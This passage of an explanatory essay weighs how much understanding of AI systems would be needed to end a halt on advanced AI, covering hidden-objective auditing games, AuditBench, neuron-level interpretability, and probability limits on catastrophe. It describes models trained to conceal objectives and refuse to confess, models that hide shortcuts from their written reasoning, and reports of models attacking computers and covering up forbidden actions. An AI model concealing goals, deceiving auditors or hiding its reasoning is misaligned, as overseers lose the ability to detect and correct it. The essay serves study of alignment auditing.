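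It would also be hard to tell whether an AI had passed, because for some time an AI that had finished would look the same as one that was waiting for a better opportunity.

### Stating the wrong goal and acquiring the wrong goal

Builders can fail by specifying a goal that differs from what they mean. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, published on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky explained alignment, gives the example of ordering an AI to paint all cars pink. The AI might fill the reachable universe with tiny pink cars. It might also paint everything pink in case some of it turned out to be a car, or use cheaper white paint and shine a pink light on it.

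This kind of failure looks less threatening than it did when MIRI devised its test problems. A current language model asked to plan the painting of a car park will not suggest tiny cars. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides the control of an AI's motives into four steps. The AI must follow instructions where testing is safe, it must not be faking, it must keep following instructions when it could do real damage, and the instructions must rule that damage out. Carlsmith thinks the last step may be fairly straightforward, because an attempt to take over the world would flagrantly violate almost any reasonable instruction. AIs that follow instructions could also help people find loopholes in those instructions.

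If he is right, builders need less than a full solution to the diamond problem. They could state the goal in English and rely on the AI to understand what "diamond" means. But a system can understand an instruction without having the goal it describes, just as a fraudster can understand what his victims want without wanting it for them.

Training can also produce a system with a goal its builders never chose. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* uses strawberries as an example. A teacher shows an AI objects through a webcam and labels each one as a strawberry or not. The teacher uses the label "strawberry" to mean that a real strawberry caused the image, but the AI receives only pixels and may learn to seek those instead. A good photograph of a strawberry would then satisfy the AI's goal as well as the fruit would, and all the teacher's labels would be consistent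 with that goal.

Yudkowsky argues more generally in *AGI ruin* that training can measure and adjust what a system does, but nobody has a systematic way to put a particular goal inside it or to verify that the goal is there. Human ratings don't solve the problem, because a system can also earn a high rating by deceiving or replacing its raters.

Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that has none of these worries. It trains an AI in video games to pursue objectives described in English, let certain characters remove it from play, and leave most of the landscape intact in Minecraft. The AI also learns to answer moral questions correctly. The team concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes able to act effectively in situations far from its training, but its restraint doesn't carry over to them.

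Soares expects this because the world corrects an AI's false beliefs whatever its goals are, so many kinds of training push it towards the same accurate ways of thinking. Nothing comparable pushes its goals towards the ones its builders intended. His evidence is mainly human evolution, and a commenter on the essay objected that any successful method of alignment would exploit some difference between evolution and AI training. The human example therefore doesn't show which methods will fail. Soares has not shown that restraint must break down, but OpenMind's test results would be just as good whether or not it was going to.

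### What would count as a check

Carlsmith agrees that nobody can safely test an AI in the situations that matter most, those in which it really could take control. But he doesn't think this makes confidence impossible. He is sure that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, though the friend has never had the chance. Researchers can also study an AI much more closely than anyone can study a friend. They can test it in a vast number of situations, changing one thing at a time, and repeat the tests after each round of training. AIs may soon have been tested far more than the people who are trusted with great power.

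Such evidence is much weaker if the AI behaves well because it recognises the tests. Carlsmith therefore also wants tools, including interpretability, that make an AI's thinking more transparent.

Suppose a company says that its AI wants to make diamonds, and researchers use interpretability to check. They might find parts of the network that respond to diamonds, but a jeweller's chatbot would have those too. They would also need to show that the concept guides the AI's plans, for example by altering it and correctly predicting how the plans change. Finally, they would have to rule out some other goal that takes over in conditions they haven't tried. This last step seems much the hardest, because they would have to account for everything in the network that could affect the AI's choices.

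In 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, proposed a standard that would test how well a developer understands its model, instead of testing the model itself. Examiners would judge whether the company could explain what sort of model it had produced, and why its training had produced that sort and not another. The required understanding would increase with the model's abilities. Hubinger proposed this as a safety standard for companies, but a treaty could also use it as a condition for ending a halt.

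He prefers it to a test of good behaviour because a system may try to fool the examiners in such a test. Preventing a deceptive system from arising might be easier than catching one. Hubinger's follow-up, *When can we trust model evaluations?*, accepts that behavioural tests are probably adequate for measuring what a model can do. A model would find it hard to hide an ability that its developers were training it to display, but it could easily pretend to be aligned.

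The trouble is that Hubinger could not say how to measure understanding. He considered several existing methods and found a way to cheat, or a serious gap, in each:

- In causal scrubbing, developers say which parts of a network produce some behaviour. They then scramble the other parts and see whether the behaviour survives. A developer could pass by declaring that every part matters for everything.
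- In an auditing game, one team plants something in a model and another team looks for it. This measures how good the second team's tools are, but not how well anybody understands a new model.
- Developers could predict how a model will act in unfamiliar situations. But they might get the answers by training a similar model and watching it, without learning why it acts as it does.

Prediction also doesn't cover the case that worries Hubinger most. A model might behave well until it sees something that examiners can't produce in a test, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factor.

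In later comments he added two more ideas. Developers might have to remove an unwanted behaviour by deleting training examples, without adding corrective ones, which would show that they knew where the behaviour came from. Or they might have to explain exactly why every past failure had occurred. He thought the second might be enough if AI advanced slowly, but it would be a risky standard for anyone who expects no chance to recover from the first serious failure.

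### Searching for a hidden objective

Anthropic ran an auditing game of its own in 2025, which VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes. The company trained a version of Claude to please its reward model, the program that predicts human ratings during training, even where this was not what people wanted. The researchers invented 52 reward model quirks, such as giving recipes higher ratings for including chocolate where it doesn't belong, and taught Claude about them. They then trained it not to reveal its objective when asked. Building this one model took several months.

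Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and failed despite a lot of effort.

The result is encouraging, but interpretability was only part of the reason for it. Some researchers used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into simpler pieces, and found pieces that became active when the objective was relevant. The training data also contained written descriptions of the quirks, which a search could find. Another method didn't require looking inside the model. The researchers had trained Claude to hide its objective when it spoke as the assistant, but it sometimes revealed the objective when they made it write the user's next message. An objective that a model acquired by accident would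 come with no written description and might not be so easy to expose.

Human investigators can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published later in 2025, AI agents took their place. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were important to these successes. The researchers had used the same game to develop the agents, so the 42% rate may overstate the agents' ability.

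Interpretability helped less in a larger test. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour in 56 models, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

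The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation. Its best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool had a second AI write many different openings for the model to continue, and required no access to the model's internals. Interpretability tools helped somewhat on the easiest models, which had learnt their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learnt from example conversations. Sparse autoencoders, which had helped the human teams in 2025, gave little benefit on any type of model. In some cases a tool uncovered useful evidence but the investigator failed to draw the right conclusion from it.

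A failed search is weak evidence that there is nothing to find. Suppose that one model in ten has a dangerous hidden goal, and that an audit finds such goals 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The chance that a model has one after a clean audit is

(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%

The audit has roughly halved the risk. Repeating it would remove a smaller fraction of the remaining risk, because the same tools tend to miss the same behaviours. The investigator in these tests was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of late 2026. A stronger investigator would probably find more, but the model being audited might also be better at hiding a goal if it were stronger.

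### How readable are single neurons?

Investigators would do better if they could read the network directly. Its basic units are neurons, each of which responds to certain inputs and contributes to the network's calculation. Researchers once hoped that every neuron would stand for one concept. They grew discouraged when they found neurons that responded to seemingly unrelated things. The most famous, in an image model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers built sparse autoencoders to separate those concepts.

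In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that the field misread its evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped pioneer the study of individual neurons at OpenAI. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the new explanation of the famous neuron is that it responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars. Cammarata blames much of the remaining confusion on flaws in the old image model's design. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but with a better design and the same size and training data, at least 99% were.

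Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job, if positive and negative activity count separately. The essay presents all this as a working hypothesis, but other researchers have found supporting evidence. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons break up a model's work as economically as the pieces a sparse autoencoder produces. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined both what makes neurons active and what they add to a model's calculation. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the study's sample.

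Most neurons also matter little at any given moment. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest neurons in an open model for each fragment of text. Keeping only 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the relevant parts of the model raised its loss by 2.9%.

This is less reassuring for larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number it needed grew about twentyfold, so a full explanation of a single step gets longer as models grow. The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods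 work on those companies' unpublished designs, though at least some methods probably do.

Other specialists are unimpressed. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model. Yudkowsky and Soares guessed that interpretability was at least a five-thousandth (0.02%) of the way to where it needs to be. Their guess is slightly more optimistic than Hilton's estimate, although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

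Even if Cammarata is right that neurons can be understood, understanding them does not yet reveal a model's goals. One neuron that Shone and Dunlap studied adds the name "John" both when a model discusses the author of the fourth Gospel and when it discusses John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron's job is clear, but it doesn't show whether the model is helping with a Bible quiz or helping someone crack passwords. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, is small, yet it has about 459,000 neurons, each with a positive and a negative side. If 10% of those sides lacked a single main job, about 92,000 sides would still need some other explanation.

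Neurons may be more useful for narrower checks. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), by the same researchers, compared models neuron by neuron before and after extra training, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the training had hidden in them. The method needs a clean earlier version of the model, which wouldn't exist for a goal that emerged during the model's original training. The paper also examined methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which suggests that it may be hard to train a dangerous goal out of a model and confirm that it is gone.

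### Fewer hopes of complete understanding

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that interpretability would not reliably detect a deceptive AI. Researchers might find something suspicious in a network, but they would struggle to show that they had found everything. Nanda recommended interpretability as one defence among several, and later that year his team turned from complete reverse engineering to more practical problems.

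Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. For years it aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it now favours work likely to improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the need to find out why Claude and other models have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

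Another reason is that the easiest source of evidence is getting worse. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies read it for signs of trouble. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without written reasoning than earlier Claude models could. He also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less revealing than its predecessor's.

Developers can also spoil this evidence by accident. Suppose a company wants to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, but instead penalises it for what it writes in its reasoning. The model may stop taking shortcuts, or it may keep taking them and stop mentioning them. Its written reasoning alone wouldn't show which had happened.

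Yudkowsky warned of this in *AGI ruin*, before companies relied on written reasoning. He argued that training against detected bad thoughts partly reduces them and partly makes them harder to detect. The same would apply to a detector that reads neurons. Developers can avoid the problem by using a detector only to flag bad thoughts and never training against it, but then they need another way to correct what it finds.

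MIRI's co-founder thinks the main limit of interpretability is that it might reveal that a moderately strong AI was planning to kill people, but would not tell anyone how to build a stronger one that wasn't. Lindsey's team hopes to do better by tracing bad behaviour to its causes in training and anticipating how future training will shape a model. If the team could do this reliably, it would be repairing goals as well as detecting them, and would come close to meeting Hubinger's standard.

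Yudkowsky also complains that a warning would achieve little, because if one company refused to run a dangerous system, a rival would build its own within a couple of years. That depends on the rival being free to continue. Under an enforced halt, a detector that could only raise the alarm would be much more useful, since researchers would have time to work out what had gone wrong.

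## Could a limit on the probability of catastrophe be the standard?

Regulators license nuclear power stations without a complete account of everything that could happen inside them, but the operator has to show that a meltdown is unlikely enough. Some critics of the AI companies would treat advanced AI the same way, by setting a limit on the probability of catastrophe and forbidding any system whose developer couldn't show that it met the limit. People could compare an estimated probability with the limit even if they disagreed about what it means to understand a neural network.

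### One in 100 million

Stuart Russell has put a figure on the limit. In December 2025 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI that the risk of extinction people would accept as reasonable is "closer to 1 in 100 million per year", as PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reports. He wanted it to be no worse than the risk from asteroids. The figure fits, because an asteroid as large as the one that killed off the dinosaurs hits Earth roughly once in 100 million years. According to The New World, he would make developers show that they meet a limit before release. He told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence.

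Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year may not be strict enough, even though it amounts to an average of only 80 deaths a year among the roughly eight billion people alive. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent asked what existing rules on radiation hazards would imply for an experiment that might kill everyone. He arrived at a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, ten million times stricter than Russell's, without counting future generations.

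Kent was responding to physicists who had assessed a new particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State. They wrote that a bound of about one in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew such remarks after he objected. He wants people to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposes a risky experiment, with advice from experts who have no stake in it.

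AI developers' estimates are far above both limits. Evan Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Musk has given estimates as high as 20%, and Dario Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Scher and colleagues, who cite a range of 10–25% from Amodei, argue that accepting even a 10% chance of extinction would be wholly inconsistent with how people manage other risks. Spread evenly over ten years, 10% is about 1% a year, or a million times Russell's limit.

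These are personal guesses made without a standard method, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, and people count different outcomes as catastrophe. But the gap is so wide that the guesses needn't be accurate. Even if Hubinger's guess is a thousand times too high, the risk is still a thousand times the limit.

### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark wants companies to calculate the probability that they will lose control of a superintelligence, which he calls the Compton constant. PC Gamer reports that his own figure is 90%. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), a paper Tegmark co-wrote, studies how well weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones. It suggests that applying the same method in more realistic settings could produce an estimate of the constant.

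The name refers to Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago branch of the American atomic bomb project. In 1942 his colleague Edward Teller wondered whether a bomb might start nuclear fusion in the nitrogen of the air and burn the whole atmosphere. In the version told in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Robert Oppenheimer asked Compton what risk was acceptable, and Compton said three in a million. Calculations put the risk below that, so the first nuclear test went ahead in July 1945.

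Much of this story is doubtful. It comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing Compton. Nautilus and Kent both give Buck's figure as three in a million, but Tegmark's paper gives 3 in 100,000 and calls the story apocryphal. *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan 2023) gives one in three million.

Kent could find no calculation that would produce such a probability. He asked Hans Bethe, who had led the project's theoretical division. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe had already told Horgan in 1991 that Compton never saw the calculations. Compton apparently never disowned Buck's article, so he may well have believed in a limit of three in a million, but no one had calculated a risk to compare with it.

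The physicists relied on a physical argument instead. A fusion reaction can spread through air only if it releases energy faster than the hot gas loses it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller made this comparison in a 1946 paper, which the historian Alex Wellerstein summarises in a note to Horgan's article. They assumed that nitrogen fuses more easily than they thought likely, and the losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. At the worst temperature the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, which made them a little uncomfortable. But that temperature was tens of billions of degrees, far hotter than any bomb they had in mind could make the air.

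Later physicists could check and improve the argument. One group reworked it in 1951. In the 1970s another group calculated that a runaway reaction would need a bomb of 20 million megatons and an ocean with twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. With AI, by contrast, many people have offered a probability, but nobody has the equivalent of the energy calculation.

### How aircraft and reactors meet their limits

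The best-known numerical limit comes from aviation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites 1988 guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration. Under that guidance, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing its flight and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour.

The regulation requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", and the guidance sets the limit at one in a billion per hour. FAA's *14 CFR 25.4* (2024) defines an extremely improbable failure as one that nobody expects to happen during the combined working lives of all aeroplanes of a given type. The number and the definition roughly agree. If a thousand aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, a failure with a probability of one in a billion per hour has about a 6% chance of happening to any of them.

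Regulators derived the figure from experience. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. That gave a target of one in ten million for all such faults together. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred potentially catastrophic faults and divided the target equally among them.

No manufacturer flies a prototype for a billion hours. Suppose that an aircraft crashes only if three pumps fail in the same hour, and that each pump fails once in 1,000 hours. Testers can measure that rate in a few months. If the pumps fail independently, the chance of losing all three in a given hour is

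1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

The multiplication is correct only if nothing can stop all three pumps at once, and the engineers need to know the machine well enough to tell. They have been wrong, as in 1989, when a fan disc burst in the tail engine of a DC-10 over Iowa and the damage drained all three of the plane's hydraulic systems. The FAA's current guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, has a section on justifying the assumptions, data and methods behind a calculated probability.

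The limits for nuclear power are looser. The US regulator wants the expected frequency of a large core meltdown to be below one in 10,000 years, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). British regulators consider a risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Russell has said that people accept a one-in-a-million annual risk of a meltdown, a hundredth of the American figure.

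Engineers can also check these calculations against experience. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have had serious meltdowns, three of them at Fukushima in 2011, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. The comparison isn't quite fair, because many of these reactors were older designs not built to meet the modern target. Still, engineers could study each accident and revise their models, whereas nobody could revise an estimate of the risk of human extinction after it happened.

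### Why testing cannot reach the number

A developer might hope to skip the theory and simply run enough tests. Suppose an AI causes a disaster in each trial with probability p, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a disaster is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see a clean run can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

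(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 30 clean trials, the risk could still be as high as about 10% per trial. Kent stresses that a bound of this kind is not an estimate of the risk. To lower the bound to one in 100 million, testers need about 300 million clean trials.

Russell's limit applies to the whole world over a year, so strictly each trial would be a year of people living alongside the AI, and the test would take 300 million years. Developers would have to use a shorter trial, such as a conversation, but this would not shorten the test if any conversation could end in catastrophe. A popular chatbot can have 300 million conversations within days. However, if it has 100 billion a year, the limit for each is one in 10¹⁹. Showing that takes 3 × 10¹⁹ conversations without a catastrophe, which at the same rate is 300 million years again.

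Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined the same difficulty for flight control and other critical software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Establishing a rate of one failure per billion hours would, by the rule above, take three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running continuously. Butler and Finelli also considered statistical models that predict future failures from the rate at which testers find and fix bugs, but these also need impractical amounts of testing.

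They then considered having separate teams write versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If the versions failed independently, their failure rates would multiply like those of the pumps. But experiments had shown that different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. At such low failure rates, proving that a particular set of versions was independent would take as much testing as before. For software, aviation regulators therefore rely on a disciplined process of specification, review and testing instead of a measured failure rate.

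An AI's trials are even less independent. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so if one copy would betray its users given a real opportunity, the others probably would too. Suppose there is a probability q that the model has a hidden goal which it will act on only when it can succeed, and a probability p that it otherwise causes a disaster by accident. The total risk is

q + (1 − q)p

More ordinary testing can keep reducing p, but it gives no information about q if the model behaves well in every trial. A model with a 1% chance of having such a goal before 300 million clean trials still has a 1% chance afterwards.

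The trials are also unrepresentative. The 3/n rule assumes that future cases come from the same population as the tested ones, but an AI more capable than any tested has options that its predecessors lacked. Even correctly run trials of those predecessors could therefore fail to measure its risk.

### A number needs a reason behind it

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants a guarantee of safety to include both a probability and "a reason to believe that number". For a pump, that reason is our knowledge of pumps. For AI, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests two possible reasons, a comprehensive understanding of the model's internals or a formal proof, but acknowledges that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. A numerical limit therefore still requires understanding. Russell seems to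 agree. When lawyers asked him whether the risk of extinction could be reliably expressed as a percentage, he said it was very difficult, "partly because we don't understand how these systems work".

The limit does imply a standard of understanding, and a demanding one. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that a risk estimate holds only if the calculation behind it is right. Suppose a developer presents an argument that the annual risk is one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and the risk would be 1% if it did, the possibility of a mistake alone contributes a risk of one in 100,000, a thousand times Russell's limit. Experts do make such mistakes. In 1954 American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb that exploded with two and a half times the predicted force, because they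 had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would hardly react.

Companies might complain that nobody could meet such a standard, so the limit amounts to a ban. Russell answered this complaint in a 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, by imagining an aviation industry that had bred giant birds to carry passengers. The breeders could not give regulators evidence of safety, because the birds kept eating the passengers or dropping them in the ocean. He thinks AI companies have likewise chosen a technology about which nobody can make high-confidence statements, and that this is their problem, not the human race's. He would rather build AI from parts that people understand, so that engineers could analyse it as they do a power station. Because "safe" is too vague to prove, he would begin by prohibiting specific behaviours, such as an AI copying itself without permission or breaking into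 other computers.

### Asking experts for the number

Regulators often have to act without enough data, and they can ask experts for numerical estimates. In structured expert judgement, each expert answers questions separately and gives a range of uncertainty. In one well-known version, the organisers already know the answers to some of the questions, and they give more weight in the final estimate to experts who do well on those. Engineers have used such methods for reactor accidents, and geologists for volcanic eruptions.

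The approach suits some AI risks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes limits on the expected harm from misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Analysts would break each danger into scenarios, then estimate the harm without AI and how much AI adds. Measurements such as benchmark scores would help set the numbers in the risk model, and past attacks provide some evidence. The paper uses a different approach for AI that automates AI research, the case closest to what advocates of a halt fear.

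Nobody has a track record in predicting the loss of control over a superintelligence. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on ordinary predictions, debate the risks for months. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The debate did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. Even the lower figure, averaged over the years to 2100, is nearly 5,000 times Russell's limit.

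Expert judgement is therefore more useful for keeping a halt in place than for ending one. If well-informed people can't bring their estimates of the probability of catastrophe below a few in a thousand, a regulator has good reason to refuse permission. But if a panel estimated one in 100 million, nobody could tell whether its members were able to distinguish that from one in 100,000, because testing this would take a vast number of similar forecasts.

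A limit based on such judgements might still leave a large risk. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 40%. Both figures are the group's own judgements in a worked example.

The companies have mostly avoided putting numbers on acceptable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 7% on setting a risk tolerance, because it did not specify how much risk the company would accept. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticises phrases such as "meaningful uplift" to bioweapon makers as too vague to enforce consistently. Many organisations also assess only marginal risk, the amount a new model adds to some baseline. If the baseline keeps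 rising, the total risk can grow without anyone breaking a limit. A hundred models that each add a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe together bring the chance to about 9.5%.

### More assurance for more dangerous systems

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would make the evidence a developer needs depend on the system's autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or take complex actions in the real world without much supervision, as a self-driving car does. It is strong in generality if it can do many things its makers never specifically trained it for, as GPT-4 could. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, as the protein-folding program AlphaFold does. He thinks the danger is greatest when a system is strong in all three.

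| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | A safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below authorised levels; independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees such a limit; also controllability, an off switch nobody can remove, alignment with human values and resistance to misuse |
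| 4 | Above 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ a second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

This is more practical than a single limit for all AI. A chess program needs no proof that it won't cause a catastrophe, and a company can avoid the heaviest requirements by leaving out one of the three properties. Aguirre admits that leaving one out may be harder than it sounds, because improving one tends to improve the others. By his definitions, the leading models of late 2026 probably belong in at least tier 3, since they work on long tasks by themselves, cover almost every subject and match experts in many.

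Aguirre doesn't say what the "authorised levels" of risk should be, so a regulator would still have to choose between a limit like Russell's, one like Kent's and a much weaker one. In his main text, Aguirre asks for numerical guarantees before development at the top end of the scale, but under his table, a tier 3 developer could train the system with only an approved plan and provide the guarantee later, before release. If the system could escape or deceive its makers during training, the guarantee would come too late.

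Tier 4 is Aguirre's version of a halt on superintelligence. The prohibition lasts until countries agree to raise the limit on computing, and he suggests they might do so once safety guarantees are "provable". For the most powerful systems, then, a low estimate of risk would not be enough for him, and developers would again need a proof.

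## Who must have the understanding, and who decides that it suffices?

An AI might produce the proof or theory that ends a halt. AI already writes long mathematical proofs largely on its own, and most of the written conditions don't rule out using it for alignment research too. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, doesn't require alignment researchers to be human. But MIRI's staff advise against relying on AI for this work, and Yudkowsky would rather leave it to people more intelligent than anyone alive. Whether people or AI do the research, someone has to judge it and declare the halt over.

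### Would a theory written by AI count?

Someone who distrusts Claude can still accept its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, because a simple program checks every step. A theory of alignment would have to make claims about real neural networks, for example that a certain kind of training produces honest models. A proof checker can't confirm such claims, so people would have to weigh the experiments and arguments, and nobody could safely run the most important experiments.

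Some of the written conditions seem to require human understanding. PauseAI wants to wait until people know how to build the systems safely, and that condition would not be met if only an AI knew how. Under the 2025 statement, an AI's theory would at least have to convince scientists.

MIRI's researchers worry that it could convince them and still be wrong. Scher and colleagues doubt that early AIs would be both capable and trustworthy enough for the work. They allow that the plan might succeed if companies were far more cautious than the field is today, but they still call it "an irresponsible gamble".

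In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares also object that people can't tell right solutions from wrong ones, or honest ones from traps. Developers who find a flaw in an AI's plan can keep asking for another plan until they find no flaws, but the last plan may still have flaws that they can't see.

Suppose 1% of an AI's plans would work, and reviewers approve every good plan and catch 95% of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 plans, they would approve 100 good ones and 495 bad ones, so about five in six of the approved plans would fail. In most fields people could try a bad plan and abandon it, but here the first bad plan they tried might leave them no chance to try another. These numbers are invented. A better AI would offer a larger share of good plans, while a deceptive one would offer bad plans that reviewers were more likely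 to miss.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point to the field's record. They argue in their book that researchers still can't tell good plans from bad ones, despite having had years to assess other people's plans with nobody trying to fool them.

An AI could mislead people without meaning to. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider AIs that do research and are not scheming. They argue that much alignment research consists of "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Training an AI to satisfy its reviewers leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. Those mistakes may not resemble human ones, and some arguments may be too hard for people to evaluate. AIs that share weights and training data will also tend to make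 the same errors, so agreement among a thousand of them may be little better evidence than the opinion of one.

The paper doesn't conclude that AI can never do the work. According to the paper, developers would first have to train AI to do fuzzy tasks reliably. One approach is to train it on tasks that people can check and hope that its good habits carry over. Another is scalable oversight, in which people use AI to help supervise AI. Both are open research problems.

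### The case for using AI anyway

The main argument on the other side is about how much thinking could be done. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* imagines 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers, each running at ten times human speed, which together would do 100,000 years of thinking in a year. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies together employ about 5,000 technical researchers, so the copies would do twenty times as much thinking as they do. The copies would still have to wait for experiments to finish, but they might well think of something that people haven't.

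Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their book that a merely human-level AI couldn't solve the alignment problem, and would admit this if it were honest. Critics who expect gradual progress answer that such an AI would only have to align its immediate successor.

Joe Carlsmith takes a middle position. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he concludes that "we have a real shot" but that there are many ways to fail. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* describes two feedback loops. In one, AI speeds up the development of more capable AI, and in the other it helps people make AI safe. The safety loop has to outpace the capability loop or restrain it. If huge numbers of AIs are making AI more capable and only people are working on safety, the people will probably fall behind.

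This is a good argument for using AI in a race, but it is much weaker under a halt, when there is no capability loop to keep up with. Researchers could also still use AI during a halt. MIRI's treaty would leave existing models in use, and some of what they produce is easy to check. For example, researchers can test a tool for finding hidden goals on models in which they have planted some, even if an AI wrote the tool. So AI could do much of the work without deciding whether the final theory is right, and MIRI mostly objects to leaving that judgement to AI.

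### Handing the problem over

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would eventually leave much of the judgement to AI as well. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, a scenario that its authors recommend but don't predict. The United States and China slow AI development in the scenario, so superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can delay superintelligence but can't prevent it. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with one of the scenario's authors, describes the extra time in its introduction as a cautious decade for solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely.

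In *AI 2040*, people work with AIs of roughly human ability for much of that decade and then hand over to them. One of the scenario's authors told a reader that the AIs might by then be good enough at philosophy to solve nearly all the remaining problems. The author conceded that making them that competent may be very difficult, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully.

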